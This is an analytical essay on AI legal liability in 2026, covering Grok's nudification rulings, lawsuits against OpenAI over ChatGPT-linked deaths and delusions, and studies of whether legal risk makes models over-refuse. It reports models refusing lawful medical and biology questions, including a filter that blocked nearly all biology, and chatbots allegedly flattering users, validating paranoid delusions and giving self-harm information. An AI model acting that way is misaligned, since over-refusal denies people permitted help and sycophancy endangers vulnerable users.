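The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X did so before it deployed Grok in the EU. Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry in February, on the basis that an altered picture of a real person involves that person's personal data. In March a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI, Grok's developer, to stop Grok from producing undressed images of people without their consent in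 the Netherlands, with daily penalties if it did not comply.

EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to extend the AI Act's outright bans to systems intended for making sexual images of children or non-consensual intimate images, and to systems offered without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. Unlike Britain's "made or adapted" test, the second part of the ban can cover a general-purpose model whose developer never wanted such images. The developer can defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable.

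### Minnesota's ban and the case for regulating the tool

Minnesota has a stricter law, which forbids companies from letting users "nudify" an image. To nudify is to alter or generate a picture of an identifiable person so that it realistically shows an intimate part that the original did not. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, describes it as a strict-liability law, under which a company's safeguards and good intentions are not a defence and the state can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows this. Victims can also sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

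The case for regulating the tool is that the company can prevent the harm at one point, before there is a victim, while every later remedy is weak. A user with no skill or money can make a fake sexual image in seconds. Once it spreads, nobody can reliably remove it, and testimony to Minnesota's legislature indicated that more than half of victims do not know who made the image. Three women testified that a man they had trusted for years made fakes of them and of dozens of others.

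The state argues that a nudification feature is conduct, not speech. In its brief, it borrows a comparison from a copyright case in which a federal court likened tools for breaking digital locks to lock picks for burgling a bookshop. The comparison distinguishes selling the lock picks from reading the books. The state also relies on *Defense Distributed*, the Third Circuit's decision on gun files, and argues that xAI can't speak for users who want to nudify people because xAI claims to ban them.

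These arguments work well against an app that only undresses people in pictures, but they are weaker against a general image editor. Unlike a gun file, which goes to a printer, a picture goes to a viewer, and a Minnesota official can tell whether Grok broke the law only by looking at what the picture shows. That makes the law look content-based, and courts normally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws. xAI can also claim to speak for a different group of users, those whose lawful requests it now has to refuse.

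Masnick considers Minnesota's nudification law plainly overbroad, though he condemns nudification apps and Grok's part in the trend. The law's definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, so it could cover a woman who asks Grok to show her in a bikini. It has no exception for consent, satire or matters of public concern, while the federal publishing offence allows for all three to some extent. xAI also objects that it would be liable for what users make even when it has safeguards in place, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. *Smith v. California* gives that objection some force, because a company that must pay $500,000 for each failure has a strong incentive to block far more than the law forbids. But *Smith* concerned a criminal penalty, and an AI company can test its product, whereas a bookseller can't check every book.

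The Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's "nudification" ban. In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, calling it "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). By then xAI had changed Grok's image tools for users in Minnesota. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it gives little indication of how the judges will rule.

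Kosseff thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can penalise it for its users' images. If the Eighth Circuit requires some fault, a legislature could still pass a law that copies the EU's reasonable-safeguards condition and the federal exceptions for consent and public concern. Such a law would let the woman see an image of herself in a bikini, but would still apply to a company that released an editor like Grok's without checking how people would use it.

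## Lawsuits under general product and consumer protection law

Minnesota's nudification law is unusual in letting victims sue. Most people harmed by a chatbot have to sue under the general law on defective products, negligence and false advertising. That law applies to chatbots much as it does to ordinary products such as ladders, and plaintiffs often do not have to prove that anyone at the company knew of the conversation or wanted to harm the user. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), an analysis for the free-speech group FIRE, reports that one tracker had counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers by August 2026.

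### Four kinds of claim

If the woman who has taken eight painkillers asks whether she can take two more, the chatbot says yes, and her liver fails, her lawyers could choose among four claims.

| Claim | What she has to prove | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | The product's design made it unreasonably dangerous and caused her injury | The model tends to tell users what they hope to hear |
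| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or should have known about | Nothing tells users that the model can get doses wrong |
| Negligence | The company owed her a duty of reasonable care, breached it and so injured her | Staff never tested the model on questions about overdoses |
| Deceptive practice | The company misled consumers about the product | An advertisement presents the model as a reliable guide to medicines |

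Design defect and failure to warn are product liability claims. Liability is often strict, meaning the plaintiff need not prove that the company was careless. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's courts have used two tests for a defective design. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to justify the design. It might argue that a more cautious model would refuse harmless questions from thousands of people, and the jury would weigh that loss against the harm to her liver.

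The company's knowledge still matters in a failure-to-warn claim, but much less than in a criminal case. The plaintiff can use earlier complaints or published tests to show that the company should have known the model gave bad advice on doses.

The legal scholar Nina Brown proposed extending product liability to defamation. A public figure who sues a newspaper has to prove actual malice, and a company whose model invented an accusation will almost never have acted with it. Brown would ask instead whether the company designed the model in a way that made false accusations likely, for example by training it on unreliable data or skipping tests. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed the proposal for Jotwell in 2024, called it "a sort of hack" around the actual-malice rule and doubted that the Supreme Court would allow it. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Court required proof of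 at least recklessness before a state could punish someone for a threat, so that people would not be afraid to say lawful things. If courts apply that reasoning to injuries caused by a model's words, plaintiffs will still have to meet mental-state requirements when they sue under product liability law.

### When a broken statute proves carelessness

A plaintiff can use a content-specific law in a private lawsuit through negligence per se. Normally a jury decides what reasonable care required. Under negligence per se, a statute sets the standard, and a defendant who broke it can count as careless for that reason alone. The statute must protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm she suffered, and the breach must have caused that harm. In California, the breach creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing it did what a sensible person trying to obey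 the law would have done. Some other states treat the breach only as evidence of negligence.

Four lawsuits against OpenAI in California use this theory. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), all four rely on section 401(a) of the state's Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. One also relies on the manslaughter statute.

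Neither statute makes the families' case much easier to prove. Section 401(a) covers only deliberate acts, so the families would have to prove that OpenAI acted intentionally, which an ordinary negligence claim does not require. Involuntary manslaughter requires more serious carelessness than a civil suit does, so a family that could prove it would already have proved negligence. Anyone who based a negligence claim on the federal bomb-making or drug statutes would have the same problem.

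Licensing laws are more promising because many of them have no mental-state requirement. But a missing licence does not by itself show that the advice was bad. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor, and New York's highest court held that she still had to prove he had treated her carelessly. New York's legislature later changed that rule for medicine. If someone practises medicine there without authorisation and injures a patient as a result, the lack of authorisation is now enough evidence of negligence to support a verdict unless it is rebutted. Under that rule, the woman with the painkillers would have a good argument in New York if she could persuade a court that "yes, take two more" was the practice of medicine and that the company was practising it.

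Plaintiffs can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. It forbids "unlawful" business practices, so a claim can rest on the breach of almost any other statute, including one that doesn't itself let private plaintiffs sue. Private plaintiffs can get an injunction and their money back but not damages, so a court could order a company to change its model but not to compensate anyone for an injury.

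### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

A company's best defence to the product claims comes from *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. In 1988 two people picked and ate mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had led them to think were safe, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher for selling a defective product and for failing to check the book. The Ninth Circuit rejected both claims in 1991. It reasoned that product liability law covers a book's physical parts, such as its binding, but not the ideas or advice in it. The court also refused to make publishers investigate what they print, reasoning that authors would then stop writing about anything that might injure a reader.

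Courts have taken a similar view of other media. Tone lists failed suits over the game Dungeons & Dragons, the video games blamed for the Columbine school shooting and Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution". More recently, a girl killed herself after watching *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenager's suicide, and her family sued Netflix. The family blamed the recommendation algorithm, but the judge answered, "Without the content, there would be no claim."

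Tone would apply these cases to most of what chatbots write. Strict liability exists partly because a car buyer can't inspect the accelerator, he argues, whereas a reader can weigh an idea and reject it. He thinks that if a chatbot is not like a book, it is at most like a stranger giving advice. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a visitor drowned after a man taunted him into jumping into a trench of water. Pennsylvania's supreme court held that the man was not liable for the taunts, because an adult in full possession of his faculties can decide for himself.

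But Putnam had neither written nor edited the mushroom guide. It had bought copies from a British publisher, so a duty to check them would have fallen on a company that had no part in the mistake, whereas a chatbot's developer built the system that made the mistake. The Ninth Circuit also distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which courts treat as products, and suggested that software might be a product too if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. *Yania* is also an awkward comparison, because the stranger in that case was talking to a competent adult, while some of the people in the chatbot cases were children or severely deluded.

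Law professor Jane Bambauer expects negligence cases to depend on whether a company owes its users a duty of care, which will in turn depend on what the court compares the chatbot to. If the court compares it to a book, the company will usually owe no duty, but if the comparison is to a doctor or lawyer, the duty may be demanding. She also considers treating the developer like the parent of "wandering precocious children", who can be liable for supervising them poorly. She admits this comparison is strained, but it would direct attention to whether the company had a way to find and correct repeated mistakes, which it can control better than any single answer.

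Much may depend on how a plaintiff describes the defect. A missing age check is a defect regardless of what the model writes, and Judge Conway let claims of that kind proceed in *Garcia*. A complaint that ChatGPT told a man his mother was spying on him is about an idea, and *Winter* counts heavily against it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is harder to classify because it shows only in the model's words. But a sycophantic model would probably have agreed with the man if he had believed the opposite, so a court that penalised the tendency would not be penalising any particular idea. This may be the plaintiffs' best answer to *Winter*, though the argument is weaker when the harm comes from one wrong fact, such as the drug advice that Sam Nelson's parents blame for his death.

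### What is before the courts

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled in any of the cases below on whether OpenAI is liable or whether ChatGPT is a product.

| Case | Legal basis | Decided so far |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated California cases | Product liability, negligence, Unfair Competition Law; wrongful death in some | One judge will manage them together |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* (federal court, California) | Much the same | The case need not wait for the state cases |
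| Florida (1 June) | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance | The case belongs in state court |
| Eight states (14 October) | Mainly state consumer protection law | Nothing yet |
| Texas (23 October) | Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a children's online safety law | Nothing yet |

Judge Stephen Murphy ordered twelve California cases to be coordinated on 3 February 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported the move. Adam Raine's parents, who filed the earliest case in August 2025, opposed it, as did the bank representing the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was murdered. The order also paused the cases until a new judge took them over.

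Lawyers for the families described eight of the cases in their request. All concern GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and harm that occurred in or after April 2025. Five are about deaths, including those of two boys aged 16 and 17, and three are about people who survived after allegedly developing delusions. The families say that OpenAI built GPT-4o to foster dependence through human-like mannerisms, constant availability, heavy flattery and a memory that stored intimate details. These complaints are mostly about design, but according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT gave the people who died information about how to harm themselves, which is a complaint about content.

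OpenAI's defence in *Raine v. OpenAI* relies heavily on causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that Adam told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that it urged him more than 100 times to seek help. These claims could persuade a jury that his death had other causes. But the number of those messages could also help his parents, who can ask why ChatGPT kept the conversation going if it had detected the danger 100 times.

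More cases are likely to join the coordinated proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix report that the lawyers who filed the four private suits on 14 October expect those suits to join it. On 13 October, a mother filed a separate proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

### The murder-suicide case

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then killed himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him and trying to kill him. Both estates sued OpenAI. The mother's case is one of the coordinated cases, and Emily Lyons, the administrator of the son's estate, sued in federal court.

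OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause *Lyons* in favour of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg, who had ruled on Meta's advertising tool in *Bouck* the month before, refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that the state case might not settle the federal one, because a duty to warn depends on which risk the company knew or should have known about. OpenAI might have known that ChatGPT could worsen a user's risk of suicide without knowing that it could lead him to kill someone else. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as accusing the company of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law" on when a federal court should give way to a state court.

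Seeborg ruled only on where and when the claims could proceed. The case is now before another judge, William Orrick, according to the estate's lawyers at Hagens Berman. Orrick may have to decide how far *Winter* extends, and as a federal judge in the Ninth Circuit he has to give it more weight than California's own courts do. Those courts can depart from *Winter*, although they have their own precedent in the Osbourne case, decided by a California appeals court.

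Lyons relies in part on the consumer-expectations test, arguing in her complaint that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions" and endanger his family. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that she also accuses OpenAI of practising psychology without a licence. This accusation could strengthen her case, but she does not need it to win on product liability.

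### The states' lawsuits

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) centers on OpenAI's marketing. It describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and social media posts that present it as a way to manage one's health. It quotes Sam Altman's promise of a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and says the advertisements never mention that ChatGPT can make things up. OpenAI can reply that Altman's line was puffery, an exaggeration that no sensible buyer takes literally. That reply is less persuasive for the health posts, because people act on medical information.

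A practice can be deceptive under the Florida act if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, even if the company did not mean to mislead. The state can collect a civil penalty if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, so the total could be large if a court counted each user who saw an advertisement as a separate violation.

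The complaint disclaims any federal claim and cites federal statutes only as evidence of public policy. Florida presumably wanted to stay in its own courts, and a federal judge sent the case back there in September. Besides its consumer claims, the state calls ChatGPT a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public rights such as health or safety. States made the same claim against opioid companies, with mixed results. Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover marketing and selling a lawful product.

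The eight states that sued in October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but they share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states dispute OpenAI's safety claims, especially those made to parents, and say it falsely presented ChatGPT as generally reliable, with examples that include bad tax advice. They also accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent, which Montana says breached its privacy law. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

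The states had recently succeeded with similar arguments. Their lawsuits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* had described an earlier complaint by Kentucky as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer laws. OpenAI says its protections for teenagers are better than those of many other AI products, and that states should make policy for the whole industry, "not just one company" (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)).

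Texas followed with its own lawsuit on 23 October. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists two counts, under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act. Texas alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions so that users will trust it and keep talking. Its attorney general, Ken Paxton, wants the court to make OpenAI block minors from ChatGPT and get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for any new model. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, notes that Paxton is running for the Senate with heavy support from Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, and that Texas has taken no action against Musk over Grok's sexual images. These are reasons to read the allegations with care, though they don't make them false.

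### Wider reach, less guidance

General law can reach conversations that subject-specific laws miss, because a product claim starts from the injury rather than the subject. No law on explosives, drugs or obscenity forbids telling a man that he is right to fear his mother, and a licensing law would cover it only if read very broadly. Subject-specific statutes also don't obviously cover flattering a lonely teenager for months. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) considers the breadth of general law a strength. He argues that old, general rules on harm and fraud adapt to new technology better than specialized statutes do, since legislators can't predict how the technology will develop and large companies tend to shape the rules legislators write. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* makes a related point in support of Florida's case, that no law has an exemption for AI.

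Dickinson's argument is strongest for fraud, where the rule is fairly clear. It is weaker for answers about dangerous subjects, because developers can learn very little in advance from a general standard. The bomb-making statute is narrow, but a company's lawyer can read it and explain to engineers which requests create a legal risk. The lawyer can't say whether a model that discusses painkillers with an anxious user is "unreasonably dangerous" until a jury decides, perhaps years later, and a jury in another state may disagree. If the cases settle, as *Garcia* did, developers won't get even that guidance.

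General law also lacks the exceptions that legislators wrote into statutes on specific subjects. Federal drug law lets people advocate drug use, export rules exempt published information, and Illinois exempts self-help materials from its therapy law. In a negligence case, a jury could in principle hold a company liable for an answer that falls under one of these exceptions, unless the First Amendment or a precedent like *Winter* prevented it. The company could argue that it acted reasonably by complying with the statute, but in most states compliance does not bar the claim.

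Deception claims have a different weakness because they concern what a company promised. A company might satisfy a court by toning down its advertisements while its model keeps giving the same answers. Paxton's proposed evaluator would avoid that result by examining the models themselves. It would then have to decide which answers about medicines or weapons are acceptable in a model for adults, and the Deceptive Trade Practices Act contains no standard for that.

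## Whether legal risk makes models refuse too much

A company that faces lawsuits over its model's answers can improve the answers or have the model give fewer of them. Critics of the lawsuits expect companies to protect themselves by making models refuse lawful and useful questions. Models do refuse too much on some subjects, and in 2026 the worst case was biology, but the company concerned gave a reason other than legal risk for those refusals. There is little evidence so far that any particular law or lawsuit has made models refuse more.

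### What a company gains and loses by answering

Suppose a company gains *b* from an answer that has a probability *p* of leading to a legal claim costing the company *L*. A company that cares only about money will answer when *b* is greater than *p* × *L*. Society gains *B*, which is usually more than *b*, because most of the benefit goes to the user and the company can't charge her for all of it.

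In an example with invented numbers, the company earns half a cent each time its model answers the question about drinking while on acetaminophen, one answer in a billion leads to a claim, and a claim costs $10 million. The expected legal cost is one cent per answer, so the company loses half a cent each time and would do better to refuse. If the answer is worth 20 cents to the average user, and $10 million is also a fair measure of the harm, each refusal costs society 19 cents.

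The law does little to penalize refusals, because nobody has a general right to an answer from a chatbot. Anthropic even bills users for requests that its biology filters stop before any output appears, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

A company may still have reasons to answer. If one refusal in a thousand drives away a customer worth $20, each refusal costs an average of 2 cents, which is more than the half cent the company loses by answering. The company could also make the model more accurate. If better training cut claims to one in four billion answers, the legal cost would fall to a quarter of a cent per answer. The company would then earn $2.5 million from answering a billion questions, so improving the model would be more profitable than refusing if the improvement cost less than that.

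Without liability, the company would answer whenever *b* was above zero, even when the answer did more harm than good. Liability can therefore prevent harmful answers while making the company refuse too much. *L* can also come from a newspaper scandal or a terrorist attack, which would affect the company's decision in the same way as a lawsuit, so a refusal doesn't show what the company was afraid of.

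### How developers make a model refuse

Many refusals come from how developers train their models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method. The company writes a policy for each sensitive category, such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content or privacy. It trains the model on examples that apply the policy, then has it attempt many answers and scores each one. Before GPT-5, the scoring rewarded the model for correctly choosing whether to comply or refuse, based on the user's apparent intent.

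That approach made refusals depend heavily on wording. The researchers asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two versions of a question about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that read more like a request for help, although both asked for the same facts.

Some companies also use filters, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs for forbidden subjects. Anthropic writes rules, generates training examples from them and trains its filter on those examples. As a safety margin, it deliberately has the filter block some requests that are very likely harmless but close to the forbidden subjects.

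Even an accurate filter makes more wrong refusals than correct ones when harmful questions are rare. Suppose users ask 1,000,000 questions, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter blocks 95 per cent of the harmful questions and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It blocks 950 harmful questions and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95 per cent of its refusals are mistakes. If it blocked only 0.2 per cent of the harmless questions, it would still block about 2,000 of them, roughly twice the number of harmful ones.

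Whether that is too many depends on the subject. If the 950 harmful questions came from people trying to make nerve gas, blocking 19,980 chemistry students might be justified. Blocking that many people would be much harder to justify if the harmful questions were about mixing cold remedies, because many of those turned away would have been trying to avoid mixing them.

### How often models refuse lawful questions

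Early tests of over-refusal, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, used harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Newer studies tend to use requests that patients or professionals might really make. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 open medical questions in each of nine languages to four commercial models. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health, and *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's newest public model at the time with two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5, and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

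| Study | Requests | Highest refusal rate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HealMed* | Open medical questions | GPT-4o, 0.44% | Gemini 3 Flash, 0% |
| *HealthBench-Psych* | Mental-health conversations | Claude Opus 5, 1.6% | 18 of the 20 models, 0% |
| Okonkwo and colleagues | Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | Claude Fable 5, 17.4% | GPT-5, 0% |
| Okonkwo and colleagues | Rare diseases to diagnose from symptoms | Claude Fable 5, 99.4% | The other three models, 0% |
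| *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* | Harmless instructions to a robot | Llama-3.2-3B, 57.0% | Average of 72 models, 11.9% |

Most models answered nearly every ordinary medical question. *HealMed* counted only outright refusals that gave no useful information, so its figures would miss evasive answers. But *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), which counted general safety advice without a direct answer as a refusal, found no refusals in 1,600 sampled medical answers.

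Fable 5 was the exception, and its refusals were poorly targeted. Of the licensing-exam questions it refused, 92.3 per cent came from the section on basic science, such as physiology and pharmacology. It refused or wrongly answered 258 questions, 215 of which the other three models all answered correctly. It was also inconsistent, answering for two patients with Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, but refusing for a third. Okonkwo and colleagues removed the clinical framing from the rare-disease prompt, but this recovered only 9.3 per cent of the refused cases.

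These figures overstate what ordinary users lost. The researchers reached Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface, where a blocked question returned no answer. Anthropic had said at the launch in June that its older model Opus 4.8 would answer blocked questions, and Opus 4.8 got 95 per cent of the same exam questions right. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on roughly 8 per cent of its tasks, mostly science questions, while another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

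*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models that a court can run on its own computers to keep documents confidential. Telling the models that the user had a legal role made refusals 2 to 20 times as common. An earlier version of the paper, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), tested four models and found a much weaker effect in German than in French. A company worried about liability should want its model to refuse court officials less often, since their questions about a drug case are safer to answer than a stranger's. The more likely explanation is that training had left the models close to refusing these questions, and any mention of authority was enough to make them refuse.

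Refusing can look like good behaviour in other legal tests. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) counts a response as unlicensed practice if it drafts a court document tailored to the user's situation. Its example is a letter asking an immigration judge in Cleveland to consider a Mexican citizen's three American children before ordering removal. A chatbot that declined to write the letter would pass the audit, but a parent who couldn't afford a lawyer would be worse off.

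The evidence on drugs and sexual health is thinner. In *HealthBench-Psych*, the requests Opus 5 refused were mainly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about patient care. *OpenBloom* (2026), a paper on reproductive health, cites research in which GPT's safety training steered its answers away from evidence-based drug treatments. Refusal benchmarks would miss this because the model still answers, and the user can't tell what the answer leaves out. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that women often made health decisions based only on what a chatbot told them, and says it is unclear how companies' policies classify abortion where it is a crime.

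Models also answer some questions they should refuse. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors reviewed four chatbots' answers to 222 questions from patients. Depending on the chatbot, they judged 21.6 to 43.2 per cent of answers problematic and 5 to 13 per cent unsafe. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

### Partial answers

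OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method called "safe completions". Besides answering in full or refusing, the model can give general guidance without the details that would help someone do harm. If it can't safely do even that, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests something else.

The scoring multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A flat refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives 0.1 overall. A general explanation might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it to refusing. A seriously dangerous answer gets zero overall, however helpful it is.

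OpenAI also changed the test in its written policy from whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing to whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model may now outline how car thieves usually work, but it must refuse even general information if a user says he wants to blow up a building. That rule resembles the federal bomb-making law, under which otherwise lawful teaching can become a crime if the teacher knows of the student's plan. Yuan and colleagues, however, explain the policy by the risk of harm, not by the law.

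Human reviewers compared the methods on 2,000 real requests about illicit behaviour. They found GPT-5 more helpful than o3 in 56 per cent of comparisons, o3 more helpful in 32 per cent, and the two tied in the rest. They rated 90 per cent of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85 per cent of o3's. Because GPT-5 was also better than o3 in many other ways, OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions was more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other version in 30 per cent, and they were about equally safe. This is good evidence that the method itself reduces unhelpful refusals, although OpenAI designed both the method and the test.

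Outside researchers have also reduced over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) presents a training method that was best or tied for best in 13 of 15 comparisons on over-refusal and did not substantially weaken the models' resistance to harmful requests. If training alone can remove many refusals with so little loss of safety, those refusals were probably defects rather than a considered response to legal risk.

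A partial answer lets a company keep much of the benefit of answering while lowering the chance of a legal claim. This works better for questions about explosives than for questions about medicine. A student who asks how demolition charges work may be satisfied with the principle, but someone who has taken eight painkillers and asks about two more needs to be told clearly not to take them and to get help now. A vague answer could also expose the company to a claim that it failed to warn her. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which studied how users and mental health professionals perceive refusals, recommends designing refusals so that they don't add to a user's distress or make it harder to get care.

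### What companies did, and the reasons they gave

Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked" because the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. It knew the filter would block many harmless questions, but preferred this to delaying the release by weeks or months.

The refusals mostly support Anthropic's account that it was concerned about bioterrorism, though a company would rather cite that than a fear of being sued. A lawyer worried about medical claims would have wanted Fable 5 to be cautious with individual patients and relaxed about textbook physiology, but on the exam questions it was closer to the reverse. Its refusals of rare-disease cases fit a fear of malpractice claims better, but they also fit a filter that blocked nearly all biology. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Fable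 5 refused only three conversations, all of them about the biology of neurodegenerative disease.

After users complained loudly, Anthropic announced on 7 August that it had rewritten the filter's rules and retrained the filter, which cut these interventions by about 85 per cent. Silicon Canals reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had recently joined the company, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Both the refusals and their reduction therefore have explanations other than liability.

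Google's withdrawal of Gemma, its open model, is the clearest case of a company retreating after a legal complaint. At a Senate hearing in 2025, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. She told a Google executive to shut it down, and the company disabled consumer access the next day, according to RealClearBooks' *Chatbots Deserve Free Speech Rights, Too* (2025). Defamation law was part of the complaint, but a senator can put pressure on a company in ways that an ordinary plaintiff can't. Google also withdrew the model from consumers instead of making it more cautious, so the case provides little evidence about refusals on particular subjects.

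Pressure from officials can change a model's answers without any lawsuit. Jacob Mchangama, who runs the think tank The Future of Free Speech, describes officials in several countries using threats and public criticism to influence chatbots. In one of his examples, the Dutch data protection authority warned that chatbots from OpenAI, xAI and Mistral gave biased voting advice before national elections. Companies may also restrict what models say to adults because they can't reliably tell who is a child, which is one reason the free-speech group FIRE opposes extending child-safety rules to adults' conversations. Companies that sell advertising in their chatbots have another motive to restrict answers, since few brands want to appear beside a conversation about overdoses.

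Public controversy alone can affect a model through its training data. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) asked models about books that American schools and libraries have restricted. The models rarely refused but added warnings, which matched a book's reputation for controversy more closely than any formal ban. These warnings could have arisen without anyone at the companies deciding on them book by book.

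The timing of refusals can help separate these causes. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that chatbots' refusals to recommend remedies clustered on certain dates, which suggests that the companies had changed their products. The researchers mention liability as a possible motive but could not test this. Testing it would require asking the same models the same questions regularly, before and after a major ruling, and checking whether refusals rose only on the subjects the ruling affected.

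### The missing medical disclaimers

A medical disclaimer is one of the easiest legal precautions a company can take. If fear of lawsuits shaped models' answers, disclaimers should have become more common as people began to sue. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that they became less common. They asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 questions that patients commonly search for, three times each, and looked for statements that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 model to 0.97 per cent for the 2025 models.

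The disclaimers were also less common in answers about medication safety and drug interactions (2.5 per cent) than in answers about mental health (12.6 per cent). A lawyer would most want them in the drug answers, because a plaintiff can check an answer about a drug interaction against a reference book and prove in court that it was wrong. It is much harder to prove that reassurance about a low mood was wrong.

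The decline in medical disclaimers is less dramatic than it looks. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues also did not count advice to see a doctor, which a company may think protects it well enough. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that models almost always sent users with urgent problems to a professional. Sharma and colleagues tested models through programming interfaces, so they would have missed any warnings that companies put under the text box or in their terms of service.

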